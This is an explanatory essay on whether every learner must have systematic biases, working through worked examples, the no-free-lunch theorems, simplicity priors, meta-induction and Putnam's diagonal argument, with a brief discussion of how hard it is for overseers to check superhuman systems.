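# Must every learner have systematic biases, and what follows for trusting superhuman systems?

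## What does it mean to say that a learner is biased?

In statistics and machine learning, a learner is any procedure, human or machine, that turns data into predictions or decisions about cases it has not seen. A doctor who has treated a thousand patients is a learner, and so is a program that has processed a million labelled photographs. The data don't include the new case, so something else has to determine what the learner predicts for it. Machine-learning researchers call this extra factor a bias. Statisticians use the same word for an error that is consistently in one direction, and psychologists and philosophers use it for a persistent departure from how one ought to judge.

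People who argue about whether intelligent systems must be biased often switch between these meanings. A learner needs preferences that its data cannot supply, which is close to a truism. Whether it must also make recurring errors is a harder question, and the one that matters to anyone who has to rely on the learner.

### Two learners and a metal bar

An electric current warms a four-metre metal bar whose ends stay at room temperature. At a distance of x metres from one end, the bar is x(4 − x) degrees warmer than the room, so the true differences at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 degrees. Someone who does not know the formula takes one thermometer reading at each of these five places. Each reading is equally likely to be exactly one degree too high or one degree too low.

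The five readings are the training cases. A hypothesis is a candidate rule that gives a temperature for every point on the bar, and learning means picking a hypothesis based on the readings. To pick one, the learner needs a loss, which measures how bad a wrong prediction is. Here the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the correct value. The final measure of success is the generalization error, which is the error rate on cases outside the training data, or the average loss on those cases when the predictions are numbers.

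Two simple learners get the same five readings. One considers only straight lines and picks the line with the smallest total loss on those readings. The other, the nearest-neighbour rule, gives each point on the bar the value of the nearest reading. The neighbour rule reproduces all five readings exactly, including the thermometer errors, while the line misses most of them. We can't tell from this which learner does better at 2.1 metres, where nobody measured.

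### Inductive bias

Infinitely many curves pass through five points, and their values at 2.1 metres can differ by any amount, so a learner needs something besides the data to choose among them. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced the word "bias" into machine learning for "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the training cases. This is now usually called inductive bias.

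Dietterich and Kong, in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*, distinguish absolute biases, which rule hypotheses out altogether, from relative biases, which only rank them. The line-fitter has an absolute bias because it cannot produce a bent profile. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) warned that if the language a program uses to state its hypotheses does not suit a concept, the program may be unable to describe the concept and therefore unable to learn it. The neighbour rule can approximate a profile of any shape, but it too has an inductive bias, because it relies on the assumption that places close together have similar temperatures, which the five readings do not establish.

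A learner with no inductive bias would have to consider every possible function, and Dietterich and Kong point out that these functions, taken together, make all futures equally likely. The no-free-lunch theorems formalize this observation. Even the common advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis requires choosing a vocabulary, because a rule that is simple in one vocabulary can be complicated in another, as the textbook section *Limitations* shows with a three-variable example.

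When a learner works with probabilities, a relative bias is a prior, the weight the learner gives each hypothesis before it sees data. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, give the example of estimating what share of a population will contract a disease from a sample of five people with no cases. The sample proportion is zero. A learner that starts by treating every possible share as equally likely, and then applies Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence), estimates one in seven, about 14 percent. Both estimates use the same data, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

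### Statistical bias

Now suppose many people repeat the exercise with the bar, each with five fresh readings. The true value at 2.1 metres is 3.99 degrees. The fitted line predicts something between 1 and 3 degrees there, however the coin tosses fall, and its average over all the repetitions is 2. The neighbour rule predicts 3 or 5 equally often, so its average is 4. Both learners are wrong every time, but the line is always too low, while the neighbour rule is too high as often as it is too low.

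Statistical bias is the gap between a learner's average answer, over repeated runs or samples, and the truth. At this point, the line has a bias of about two degrees, and the neighbour rule has a bias of one hundredth of a degree. Variance is how much a learner's answers scatter around their own average, and here the neighbour rule has the higher variance. A systematic error recurs in the same direction on the same kind of case, so repetition does not average it out. A hundred people who pool their neighbour-rule predictions will get an answer close to 4 degrees, but if they pool their lines they will get one close to 2, and their agreement may well make them more confident in it.

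The neighbour rule also has systematic error. At 3.4 metres the true value is 2.04 degrees, but the nearest reading comes from 3 metres and averages 3 degrees, so the prediction is on average nearly a degree too warm. Unlike the line's systematic error, though, the neighbour rule's shrinks as data are added. With a reading every ten centimetres, its average error stays below 0.2 degrees along the whole bar, whereas a line fitted to the same 41 readings is still about 1.4 degrees too low at 2.1 metres. Dietterich and Kong found this pattern in a harder task, sorting points on a plane into six classes. They trained each learner on many separate samples and counted a test point as a systematic error if more than half of the resulting classifiers got it wrong. Nearest neighbour made 2,074 errors on average, of which only 377 were systematic, and the systematic part approached zero as the training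 sample grew.

Statistical bias is also easy to miss if one checks in the wrong place or averages over too many places at once. The line's average errors at the five measured points are +2, −1, −2, −1 and +2 degrees. They sum to zero, so a check that averaged them across the whole bar would find no bias. Hahn and Harris describe a similar problem in people, who give too little weight to how common a condition is when they interpret a test result. This habit makes them look rash when the condition is rare and timid when it is common. Hahn and Harris therefore argue that anyone who alleges a bias should show an average error across a broad range of cases, not just an occasional mistake.

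### When a preference becomes an error

If we heat one end of the bar and cool the other, so that the temperature changes evenly along its length, the line-fitter's statistical bias disappears. Its average squared error at 2.1 metres is now about 0.2, because it uses all five readings, while the neighbour rule uses only one and has an error of at least 1. The restriction to straight lines, which caused large errors on the first bar, is an advantage here.

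An inductive bias causes systematic errors only where it does not fit the world. Dietterich and Kong's experiments with C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, illustrate this. C4.5 splits the data on one feature at a time, so the boundaries it draws between classes run parallel to the axes of the plot. On a problem whose true boundaries also ran parallel to the axes, it made 17 errors on average, none of them systematic. With the same bias, it made 2,834 errors on the six-class problem, where every boundary was slanted, and 1,788 of those were systematic.

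Whether a bias fits a problem depends on its strength as well as its direction. Dietterich and Kong note that a learner with good hypotheses available can still have high statistical bias if it favours poorer ones too strongly. The prior in the disease example has this effect in small samples. If the true share is 1 percent, the estimate averages 15 percent in samples of five, but 1.1 percent in samples of a thousand. Yet when averaged over all the shares the disease might have, the estimate's squared error in samples of five is about 0.024, compared with 0.033 for the unbiased sample proportion. A statistically biased estimate can therefore be more accurate than an unbiased one, which is why Hahn and Harris insist that "bias" in statistics does not mean "bad".

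### Bias as departure from a norm

Psychologists usually measure bias against a standard of good reasoning. In the tradition that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman founded in the 1970s, a bias is a systematic deviation from the rules of probability or of rational choice. A clear example comes from slightly older experiments, in which participants saw chips from one of two bags, one with 60 percent red chips and 40 percent blue, the other with the proportions reversed. They had to say which bag the chips came from and how sure they were. If the bags are equally likely at the start, four more red chips than blue should raise the probability of the mostly red bag to about 84 percent. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction but by too little, which researchers called conservatism.

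Bias in this sense means departing from a correct procedure, which a learner can do without losing much accuracy. People often judge two events occurring together to be more probable than the less probable event alone, which is logically impossible. A leading explanation is that they average the two probabilities when they should multiply them. Hahn and Harris cite simulations in which averaging does remarkably well when the probabilities are only rough guesses, because multiplying compounds the errors in them.

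Philosophers approach bias by asking how knowledge is possible on such thin evidence. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, restates a puzzle that she named the bias paradox. Feminist critics of philosophy had argued that nobody can be perfectly impartial and that the ideal itself is suspect, yet they also wanted to object to male bias. She asks, "If we reject objectivity, how can we explain what's wrong with bias?" Her answer starts from the fact that any finite body of evidence is consistent with endlessly many theories. Children learning a language and scientists building theories both bridge the gap with assumptions that the evidence does not contain, so someone without biases would know less. Good and bad biases can come from the same mental dispositions, and Antony distinguishes them by the environment in which they operate. She makes an exception for bias towards conclusions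 one wants to be true, because the facts do not constrain it.

*Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) describes a bias in human vision, which interprets shading as if light came from above. This assumption gives the right answer in sunlight, but it makes flat shaded circles on a printed page look like bumps and hollows. A deep-sea animal lit from below would need the opposite assumption.

Johnson defends a functional account, on which a bias is whatever steers a thinker or a machine to one conclusion when the evidence allows several. This extends Mitchell's definition beyond machine learning. Thomas Kelly, in his 2022 book, instead treats bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, which is nearer to what people mean when they call a judge biased. He replies to Johnson in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many typical biases have little to do with evidence that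 leaves the answer open. Kelly also allows a neutral sense of the word, as in "a biased coin", but Berker argues in *Comments on Kelly* (2025) against positing such a sense. The dispute is partly about a word, and its outcome doesn't affect any conclusion about the reliability of learners, as long as the preference Johnson describes and the error Kelly describes have different names.

Unfairness also needs its own name. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, observe that terms like "racial bias" and "gender bias" almost always refer to unequal treatment of groups, and that a system can be biased in this way without being biased in others. Unequal treatment is a serious subject, but the errors that matter for reliability are those about what is true or what will work.

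### The overseer's position

An overseer is the person or system that judges, corrects or approves what a learner does. In the metal bar example, the overseer can easily check the learner's answer by holding a better thermometer at 2.1 metres. Checking is much harder when the learner is a superhuman system, meaning one that outperforms the best people at a task, which may be as narrow as chess or as broad as scientific research. The overseer may then have nothing more accurate to compare the system's answers with. Consistent answers over many runs can't replace that comparison, as the example of the hundred people and their hundred lines showed.

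If outcomes eventually become known, even a much weaker overseer can check whether a system is calibrated, meaning that events it gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. For example, a forecaster is calibrated at 70 percent if it rains on seven in ten of the days for which she forecast a 70 percent chance of rain. Calibration is useful, but a calibrated system can still make systematic errors. A system that is 90 percent confident in every answer and gets nine in ten right is perfectly calibrated, even if all its mistakes are on one kind of question and in the same direction.

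The first question is whether systematic error is unavoidable for every learner, however capable, or whether more data and computing power gradually remove it, as denser readings did for the neighbour rule. The second is what an overseer who is less capable than the system can do about any errors that remain.

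## Why can no learner do without assumptions?

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner cannot avoid systematic errors by having no inductive bias. Some show that no learner succeeds in every possible situation, and others that all learners do equally well on average across all situations. The mathematics is short and undisputed, but people disagree about what it implies for learners in the real world.

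### Three breakfasts

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of someone who eats a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings. Before tasting each bowl, she predicts whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the results of the earlier bowls. There are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A learner specifies a prediction for every situation she could face: one for the first day, two for the second (after T or N), and four for the third (after TT, TN, NT or NN). With two options for each of these seven predictions, there are 128 possible learners.

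One of the 128 learners predicts T on the first day and afterwards repeats whatever happened the day before. It makes no mistakes if the history is TTT, one in TTN, TNN and NNN, two in TNT, NTT and NNT, and three in NTN. Its error rate is therefore 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one. A learner that predicts T every day does well and badly in different histories but has the same tally, as do all the other learners.

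For any learner, only one history produces a given pattern of hits and misses, such as hit, miss, hit. The learner's first prediction is fixed in advance, so a hit tells us what happened on day one. That determines the second prediction, so a miss tells us what happened on day two, and so on. The eight possible patterns over three days therefore match the eight possible histories one to one, whichever learner we choose. One pattern has no misses, three have one, three have two and one has three, so if all eight histories are equally likely, every learner should expect to be wrong half the time. A learner that hedges by stating probabilities can avoid the extreme scores, but its average error is still one half.

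### The theorem and its coin-flip proof

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the general result in the mid-1990s. It concerns classification, in which a learner assigns labels to cases. Suppose there are finitely many possible cases and two labels, and the training sample leaves some cases out. If we average over every possible labeling of the cases, weighting each equally, every learner has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the cases outside its training sample.

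The proof gives every labelling the same weight, which is equivalent to choosing the label of each case separately by a fair coin toss. The labels in the training sample then carry no information about the others, so however a learner arrives at its prediction for an unseen case, it will be right half the time. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the same argument for any number of labels. With ten labels, as in recognizing handwritten digits, every learner would be wrong on unseen cases nine times in ten.

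We can also count instead of using probabilities, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) does. Suppose there are 20 cases, each with one of two possible labels, and the learner sees the labels of 15. About a million labellings were possible at the start, and 32 of them fit what the learner has seen. For each of the five unseen cases, 16 of these labellings give it one label and 16 give it the other. A larger sample rules out more labellings, but the ones left always split evenly on every unseen case.

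The theorem requires a loss that treats all mistakes alike. In the metal bar example, the loss was the squared difference. Someone who knew only that the answer was 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees would do better to guess 2 than 0, because the expected loss is 2 for a guess of 2 and 6 for a guess of 0. This small advantage comes from how the loss is defined, not from learning.

### The worst case

In a standard 2014 textbook, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove a version that makes no claim about averages over worlds. If at least 2n different cases are possible, then for every learner trained on n cases there is a situation where its expected error is at least 1/4 but another learner makes no errors. This error is measured over all cases, including those in the training sample.

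To prove this, we take 2n equally likely cases. A sample of n covers at most half of them. On the unseen cases, the learner is wrong half the time, averaged over all labellings, so its overall error averages at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At least one labelling must produce an error at least as high as this average, and that labelling is the situation we need. A rival that outputs this labelling whatever the data are makes no errors there. The rival is trivial, but it shows that some learner can succeed in that situation.

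If an expected error of 1/4 comes from occasional large errors, those errors can't be very rare. If the error is at least 1/8 with probability p, its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8, which is at least 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7. So for at least one in seven training samples, the learner ends up with an error rate of at least 1/8.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) applies a generalized form of this theorem to language models. The number of possible inputs is unlimited, so for a training set of any size, one can pick more than twice as many inputs and construct a situation in which the model fails, whatever the training method. This is compatible with the title's claim that hallucinations can be made statistically negligible, because the theorem proves only that such situations exist, not how often they occur. The textbook proof also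 spreads the probability evenly over many cases. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) points out that once we know a few cases make up most of what the learner will meet, the original theorem no longer applies and a modified version replaces it.

### Does the average assume what it is supposed to prove?

The usual objection to the Wolpert-Schaffer theorem is that its uniform average already assumes that learning is impossible. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with the colour of the sky. If every sequence of colours is equally likely, then after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow is as likely as another blue one. All learners would be equally useless in such a world, but it doesn't follow that they are equally useless in ours. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz adds that the uniform prior over infinite sequences of two outcomes is a very strong assumption, because it gives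 probability 1 to the claims that both outcomes will be equally frequent in the long run and that no computer program could generate the sequence.

The disease estimate discussed earlier shows that "uniform" can describe different assumptions, each of which could seem neutral. The estimate of one in seven came from treating every share of sick people as equally likely. A learner who instead treats every sequence of sick and healthy people as equally likely puts the chance that the next person is sick at one in two, and would still do so after seeing five thousand healthy people.

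Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that anyone who uses the uniform average has to justify it, and that Wolpert has not done so. They keep a weaker claim that needs no average, which is that no learner working from data alone is universal. For any such learner, there is a situation in which it does badly while another does well. In the breakfast example, if the history is NTN, the learner that repeats the previous day is wrong on the second and third days, while a learner that starts with N and then always predicts a change gets all three days right.

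Some learners can still be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Gordon Belot's results on predicting infinite sequences, which show that for every learner, another learner succeeds in all the same situations and in some others. Learners can therefore improve without end, and none is the best. Belot also proves that every learner has an "evil twin", which succeeds only where the original fails. Hilary Putnam proved an early result of this kind in 1963 by showing how to construct, for any prediction program, a sequence that it fails to predict.

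### Wolpert's formula and his reply

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that he ever meant the uniform distribution as a description of the world. He treats it as a tool for proving things about other distributions. (His papers from the 1990s were bolder, and one of them declared all algorithms "equivalent, on average".) The centre of his account is a formula, which he derives first for search problems, where an algorithm looks for the best value of an unknown function:

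P(φ | A) = Σ P(f) × D(f, A)

Here f ranges over all possible worlds, and P(f) is the probability of each. D(f, A) is the probability that algorithm A reaches performance φ in world f after a given number of observations. The values of P(f) form a list that describes the world, and the values of D(f, A) form a list that describes the algorithm. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products, which is called taking their inner product, gives the probability of that performance. Wolpert has a similar formula for learning from examples. In both settings, an algorithm does well to the extent that it is aligned with the world it operates in.

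Suppose the kitchen in the breakfast example usually serves the same thing every day, so that TTT and NNN each have probability 3/8 and the other six histories share the remaining quarter equally. The learner that predicts a repeat of the previous day's breakfast then has an expected error of 28 percent. Its opposite, which starts with N and always predicts a change, has an expected error of 72 percent, and the learner that always predicts T has 50 percent. Now suppose the kitchen usually alternates, so that TNT and NTN have probability 3/8 each. The first learner's expected error rises to 72 percent, its opposite's falls to 28 percent, and the third learner's stays at 50 percent.

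Neither kitchen is anywhere near uniform, but knowing that a world is not uniform doesn't tell anyone which of these learners to use, because that depends on how it departs from uniformity. This is Wolpert's reply to critics, who often say that the theorems are irrelevant because the real world has structure. He also proves that every algorithm does equally well when averaged over all possible choices of P(f), because each world then has the same total weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the old objection applies here too, since nobody has explained why all priors should count equally. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the objective chance of a world.

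Wolpert's reply is good against anyone who thinks that knowing "the world has structure" is enough to choose a learner, but it is much weaker against someone who has reason to expect a particular kind of structure.

Wolpert's favourite illustration compares cross-validation with its opposite. In cross-validation, a common practice, one holds back part of the data, trains several candidate learners on the rest and chooses the one that makes the fewest errors on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation chooses the one that makes the most. By the theorem, it beats cross-validation in as many worlds as it loses in, when each win and loss is weighted by its size. Wolpert admits that the worlds where it wins are hard to construct, and that no scientist would want to use it. He takes this as a sign that everyone relies on an assumption nobody has managed to write down.

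### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the comparison misdescribes how such methods work. Many of them require two inputs, the data and a model, which in the simplest case is a set of hypotheses that the user supplies. Empirical risk minimization, for example, picks the hypothesis in the set with the fewest errors on the training data. If the set contains H hypotheses and the n training cases are independent draws from one distribution, the expected error of the chosen hypothesis exceeds that of the best one in the set by at most √(ln H / (2n)), whatever the distribution is. With a thousand hypotheses and ten thousand cases, that is less than two percentage points.

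By the same mathematics, the perverse method that picks the hypothesis with the most training errors comes equally close to the worst one in the set. The two methods do not seem equally justified, yet by the Wolpert-Schaffer theorem both have an expected error of 1/2. This is because, under the uniform average, the best and the worst hypothesis in such a set both have an error very close to 1/2, so there is almost nothing to gain by finding the best. One result counts training cases and the other leaves them out, but this makes little difference in practice. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and a training sample of up to a million cases, it changes the expected error by less than one in a million.

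The resulting justification is relative to the model, meaning the set of hypotheses. Someone with reason to believe that the set contains a good hypothesis also has reason to trust a method that reliably finds it. She can't avoid this condition by including every possible hypothesis. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that no guarantee of this kind exists for the set of all hypotheses, because that set can fit any labels on any number of cases.

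Any attempt to justify the model itself faces a question David Hume raised in the eighteenth century: what entitles us to expect that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones? Logic alone does not, since we can imagine without contradiction that nature changes course. Nor can we appeal to the past success of such expectations, because that argument assumes that past success is a guide to the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the no-free-lunch theorems as a mathematical version of Hume's point about logic.

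Sterkenburg and Grünwald have some sympathy with the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, who argue that Hume was wrong to look for a single principle behind all induction. Every inference needs some assumption, but no single assumption has to underlie them all. A doctor who applies the results of a trial assumes that her patients resemble those in the trial, and she can investigate that without deciding whether nature is uniform. Whatever she finds will rest on further assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this regress and say that the theorems leave Hume's problem unchanged.

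### Is the actual world simple?

Another strategy is to find one assumption broad enough to cover every problem worth solving. Lattimore and Hutter propose simplicity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer. A string of a million ones has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. Following Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, they use a prior in which weight falls exponentially with program length, and they prove that some learner does better than chance under this prior.

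They call this result "extremely weak" and give a stronger one for a learner that always picks the simplest labelling consistent with its training data. If the true labelling has a complexity of K bits and the learner trains on a small fraction θ of N cases, its error rate on the rest is at most about 2K/(θN). If K is 1,000 and the learner trains on 100,000 of a million cases, that limit is about 2 percent.

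No computer can run this learner, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The learner also needs a well-spread training sample. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its own first digit. If the learner sees only the first eight, every label is 0, the simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", and the learner gets the other eight wrong. If coin flips had decided which strings it saw, it would very probably have found the right rule. So even an ideal preference for simplicity can lead to systematic errors when the data all come from one part of the domain. Wolpert comments that this line of work assumes a particular prior, which is entirely consistent with his theorems. Lattimore and Hutter agree that the preference for simplicity is a bias, but they consider it universal in the sense that it favours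 no kind of structured problem over another.

Whether real data are simple in this sense is partly an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that random data almost never compress. The chance that a random string has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself is below one in 500,000. They compressed the labels of real datasets with the help of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable parameters. On most of the datasets, the compressed labels and everything needed to decode them took up far less space than random labels would have.

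Goldblum and colleagues also trained networks designed for photographs on tables of data, such as records of flight delays and clicks on advertisements, by turning each row into a small image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these images have nothing to do with each other, so the features that suit such a network to photographs no longer help. The networks still did well, and a bound on their error, based on how far the trained networks could be compressed, came close to their actual error. They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of how to build models. That seems too strong, because their own argument depends on what real data are like. People also collected these datasets expecting to find patterns, so the datasets may be a poor guide to problems that nobody has yet managed to learn.

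The same group found a preference for simplicity in language models. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. A short formula such as (2 + i) × i, for example, yields 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. Even untrained networks of the older GPT-2 type, with random parameters, produced repetitive sequences far more often than irregular ones. At least part of the preference must therefore come from the networks' design.

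Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains how a learner can benefit from such a preference without ruling anything out. We could let the line-fitter on the metal bar use curves of any degree, instead of only straight lines, with a penalty that grows for the higher terms. It would then draw a nearly straight line when that fits the readings, and a curve when enough readings depart from a straight line. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias.

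He also cites a bound that applies to any such learner. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of a hypothesis is at most its training error plus √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n), where K is its complexity in bits and n is the number of training cases. For a million cases and 99 percent confidence, a hypothesis that compresses to 10,000 bits has a true error at most six percentage points above its training error. If the hypothesis compresses only to a megabyte, the added term exceeds 1 and the bound is useless. Real networks can do fairly well by this standard. Researchers proved with 95 percent confidence that a network with millions of parameters, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, had an error rate of at most 16.6 percent, compared with 90 percent for random guessing.

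The bound requires the training cases to be independent draws from the distribution on which the learner will have to perform, and it is useful only if some compressible hypothesis fits them. It doesn't require the world to be simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the whole approach relies on an assumption about the learning problem for its link to good generalization. If we take the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple, we can't also use that simplicity as an independent explanation of the success, a circularity similar to the one Hume found in justifying induction by its past success.

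The experiments in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) are especially informative because the researchers could strengthen or weaken the simplicity bias. Networks had to label all 128 combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs, training on 64 and being tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ labellings fit any such training set perfectly. A learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on the test cases, as expected from the counting argument. Ordinary networks did much better, provided the target was simple.

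Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by starting the networks from more widely scattered parameters, and the networks got markedly worse on simple targets. The weakened networks were still strongly biased. The researchers estimated that, before training, the simplest labellings were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. That was not enough, because the number of labellings roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity, so complex ones swamp simple ones unless the bias cancels the growth. The bias in the ordinary networks very nearly cancelled it. Both kinds of network performed poorly on highly complex targets. The experiment used tiny problems and an approximate measure of complexity, and it doesn't show how many of the problems people care about have simple answers.

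Simple answers can also be suspect. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if engineers have failed to solve a problem for decades, a trivial solution probably doesn't exist, and one that appears to work probably relies on a superficial feature of the training data. Such a shortcut can pass a test on held-out data from the same source but fail when the system is used elsewhere. The paper proposes training a deliberately weak network on the same task. If even that network succeeds, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

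### Can induction do without assumptions after all?

In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), Schurz looks for a method that does nearly as well as the best one available, whatever happens. This is a more modest goal than proving that induction will work. His candidate is meta-induction, which tracks the records of other forecasters and gives more weight to those that have done better. A learner's regret is how much more it loses than the best fixed choice in hindsight, which here is the best single forecaster.

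A learner who copies whichever forecaster is ahead can be wrong every time if two forecasters take turns being right. Using a weighted average of the forecasts avoids this. For losses between 0 and 1 that suit averaging (convex ones), a standard method has a total regret of at most √(n ln K / 2) after n rounds with K forecasters. With ten forecasters and ten thousand rounds, this is about 107, or roughly a hundredth per round. This bound holds for every possible sequence of events and involves no probabilities. Schurz adds that forecasters who extrapolate from experience have so far had better records than those who don't, so under meta-induction we should follow them. This appeal to the past is no longer circular because meta-induction has its own justification.

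Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts the mathematics of meta-induction but rejects the conclusion drawn from it. If we average over all sequences, the meta-inductive method is wrong half the time, like every other method. This is compatible with its regret guarantee because regret compares methods on the same sequence. One method can lose heavily to another on a few sequences and beat it slightly on many, while their averages stay equal. Wolpert calls these differences head-to-head distinctions, and he argues that we have no reason to care about them under ordinary Bayesian decision theory, where only a method's own expected loss matters. He adds that scientists compare only a few theories at a time and seldom switch, so the guarantees would be weak for real science.

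Schurz and Wolpert also disagree about priors. Schurz prefers one that is uniform over frequencies, as used by the learner who estimated one in seven for the disease. Wolpert objects that statistical physics has had enormous success with a prior that is uniform over patterns. This is not a very convincing reply to Hume, because physicists use that prior for the unknown state of a gas or a magnet whose laws they already assume.

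The more serious limitation is that a method can have low regret and still make many errors. If forecasters are predicting coin tosses, all of them are wrong half the time, and so is the meta-inductive method, even though it matches the best of them. Its guarantee is relative to the pool of forecasters, much as empirical risk minimization's guarantee is relative to the set of hypotheses. This would also be true if the pool combined human and machine forecasts.

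A result from statistics seems to go further. In 1977 Charles Stone proved that some learners are universally consistent, meaning that as the data grow, their error rate approaches the lowest any rule could achieve, whatever distribution the cases come from. One such learner, a relative of the nearest-neighbour rule from the metal bar example, lets the k nearest training cases vote on the label. As the sample grows, k grows too, but as a shrinking fraction of the sample. The learner keeps its inductive bias, but the bias does no harm in the limit. Stone's theorem requires the cases to be independent draws from a single distribution, but it doesn't require the world to be simple or smooth.

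This doesn't contradict the worst-case theorem, because Stone's result fixes the distribution and lets the sample grow, whereas the no-free-lunch argument fixes the sample size and lets the bad distribution depend on it. Luc Devroye showed in 1982 that for any learner and any sample size, there is a distribution that some rule classifies perfectly but on which the learner's expected error is as close to 1/2 as one likes. Later work showed that convergence can also be arbitrarily slow on a single fixed distribution. To guarantee any particular rate, one has to assume something about the distribution, such as a smooth boundary between the classes.

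A person who relies on a universally consistent learner knows that its avoidable errors will eventually disappear, but not when. She can, however, measure its current errors on fresh cases from the same source. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that 20,000 such cases are enough to choose among 100 million candidate models, with more than 99 percent confidence that the chosen model's measured error is within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. The calculation holds however complicated the world is, as long as later cases come from the same source.

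## Can a powerful enough learner cover every case?

The no-free-lunch theorems cover every possible situation, including worlds without any pattern, where nobody expects a learner to succeed. A more modest goal is a learner that eventually masters every pattern a computer program could generate. Putnam's 1963 argument shows that no learner that is itself a program can do this, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

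A predictor is a program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time and guesses each bit before seeing it. A sequence is computable if some program prints it, bit by bit, without end. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it, so that it is always right after some point, even if nobody knows when that point has come.

### Doing the opposite

Consider the majority rule, which predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, and predicts 0 if there is a tie. To defeat it, we look at its prediction at each step and write down the other bit:

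| Bits so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |
| 10101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is the sequence 101010…, and the majority rule gets every bit of it wrong.

This procedure works against any predictor. Because the predictor is a program that always produces an answer, running it at each step and flipping its output is a program too. The sequence is therefore computable, and the predictor never gets a single bit right. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of bits. (Change the first bit of the first sequence, the second bit of the second, and so on down the diagonal, and the result differs from everything on the list.)

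Stating probabilities doesn't help the predictor, because the procedure can write down whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. Randomizing its guesses doesn't help either, because, as Shane Legg points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), a program can estimate the odds of each guess by simulation and choose the bit the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor then does no better than chance.

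Putnam aimed his argument at the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to find a formula for how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. Putnam thought scientists escape the difficulty because they can keep the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits the data, and so will settle on any true computable hypothesis that somebody eventually proposes. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, replies that this only moves the difficulty to the source of the proposals. If a program generates them, the diagonal argument applies to the program and the method together. If they come from somewhere else, a method like Carnap's could use the same proposals and do just as well.

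### A better machine but no best one

The sequence that defeats one predictor may be easy for another. Putnam saw that every learner can be improved in this way, and he concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine" (quoted in Belot 2020, *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*).

Belot's construction shows why the improvement loses nothing. For example, it can combine the majority rule with an alternation rule, which predicts 0 at the start and then the opposite of the last bit. The combined machine starts with the majority rule and switches rules whenever it makes a mistake. If it made infinitely many mistakes on some sequence, each rule would have made infinitely many of them, so neither rule would have learned that sequence. The combined machine therefore learns everything that either rule learns.

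It does make a few extra mistakes. On 111111… it makes two, while the majority rule alone makes one. In general, it makes at most 2m + 1 mistakes, where m is the number made by whichever rule does better.

The combined machine also has a sequence it always gets wrong, 110011001100…, which is another pattern most people would spot. Adding a rule for this pattern would produce an even better machine, but that machine would fail on another sequence.

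Belot obtains a predictor's "evil twin" by reversing every prediction. The twin of the majority rule, for example, gets every bit of 101010… right but fails on every sequence that the majority rule learns. The switching construction can combine a predictor with its twin as easily as any other pair, so a stronger learner can succeed on new sequences without failing on old ones, at least if success means being right eventually.

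### Trying every program

A learner that tries to predict every computable sequence by listing all programs, shortest first, and using the first one that fits the data can end up waiting forever for a prediction. This is because some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can distinguish all such programs from slow ones. The learner could set a time limit, but it might then reject the right program.

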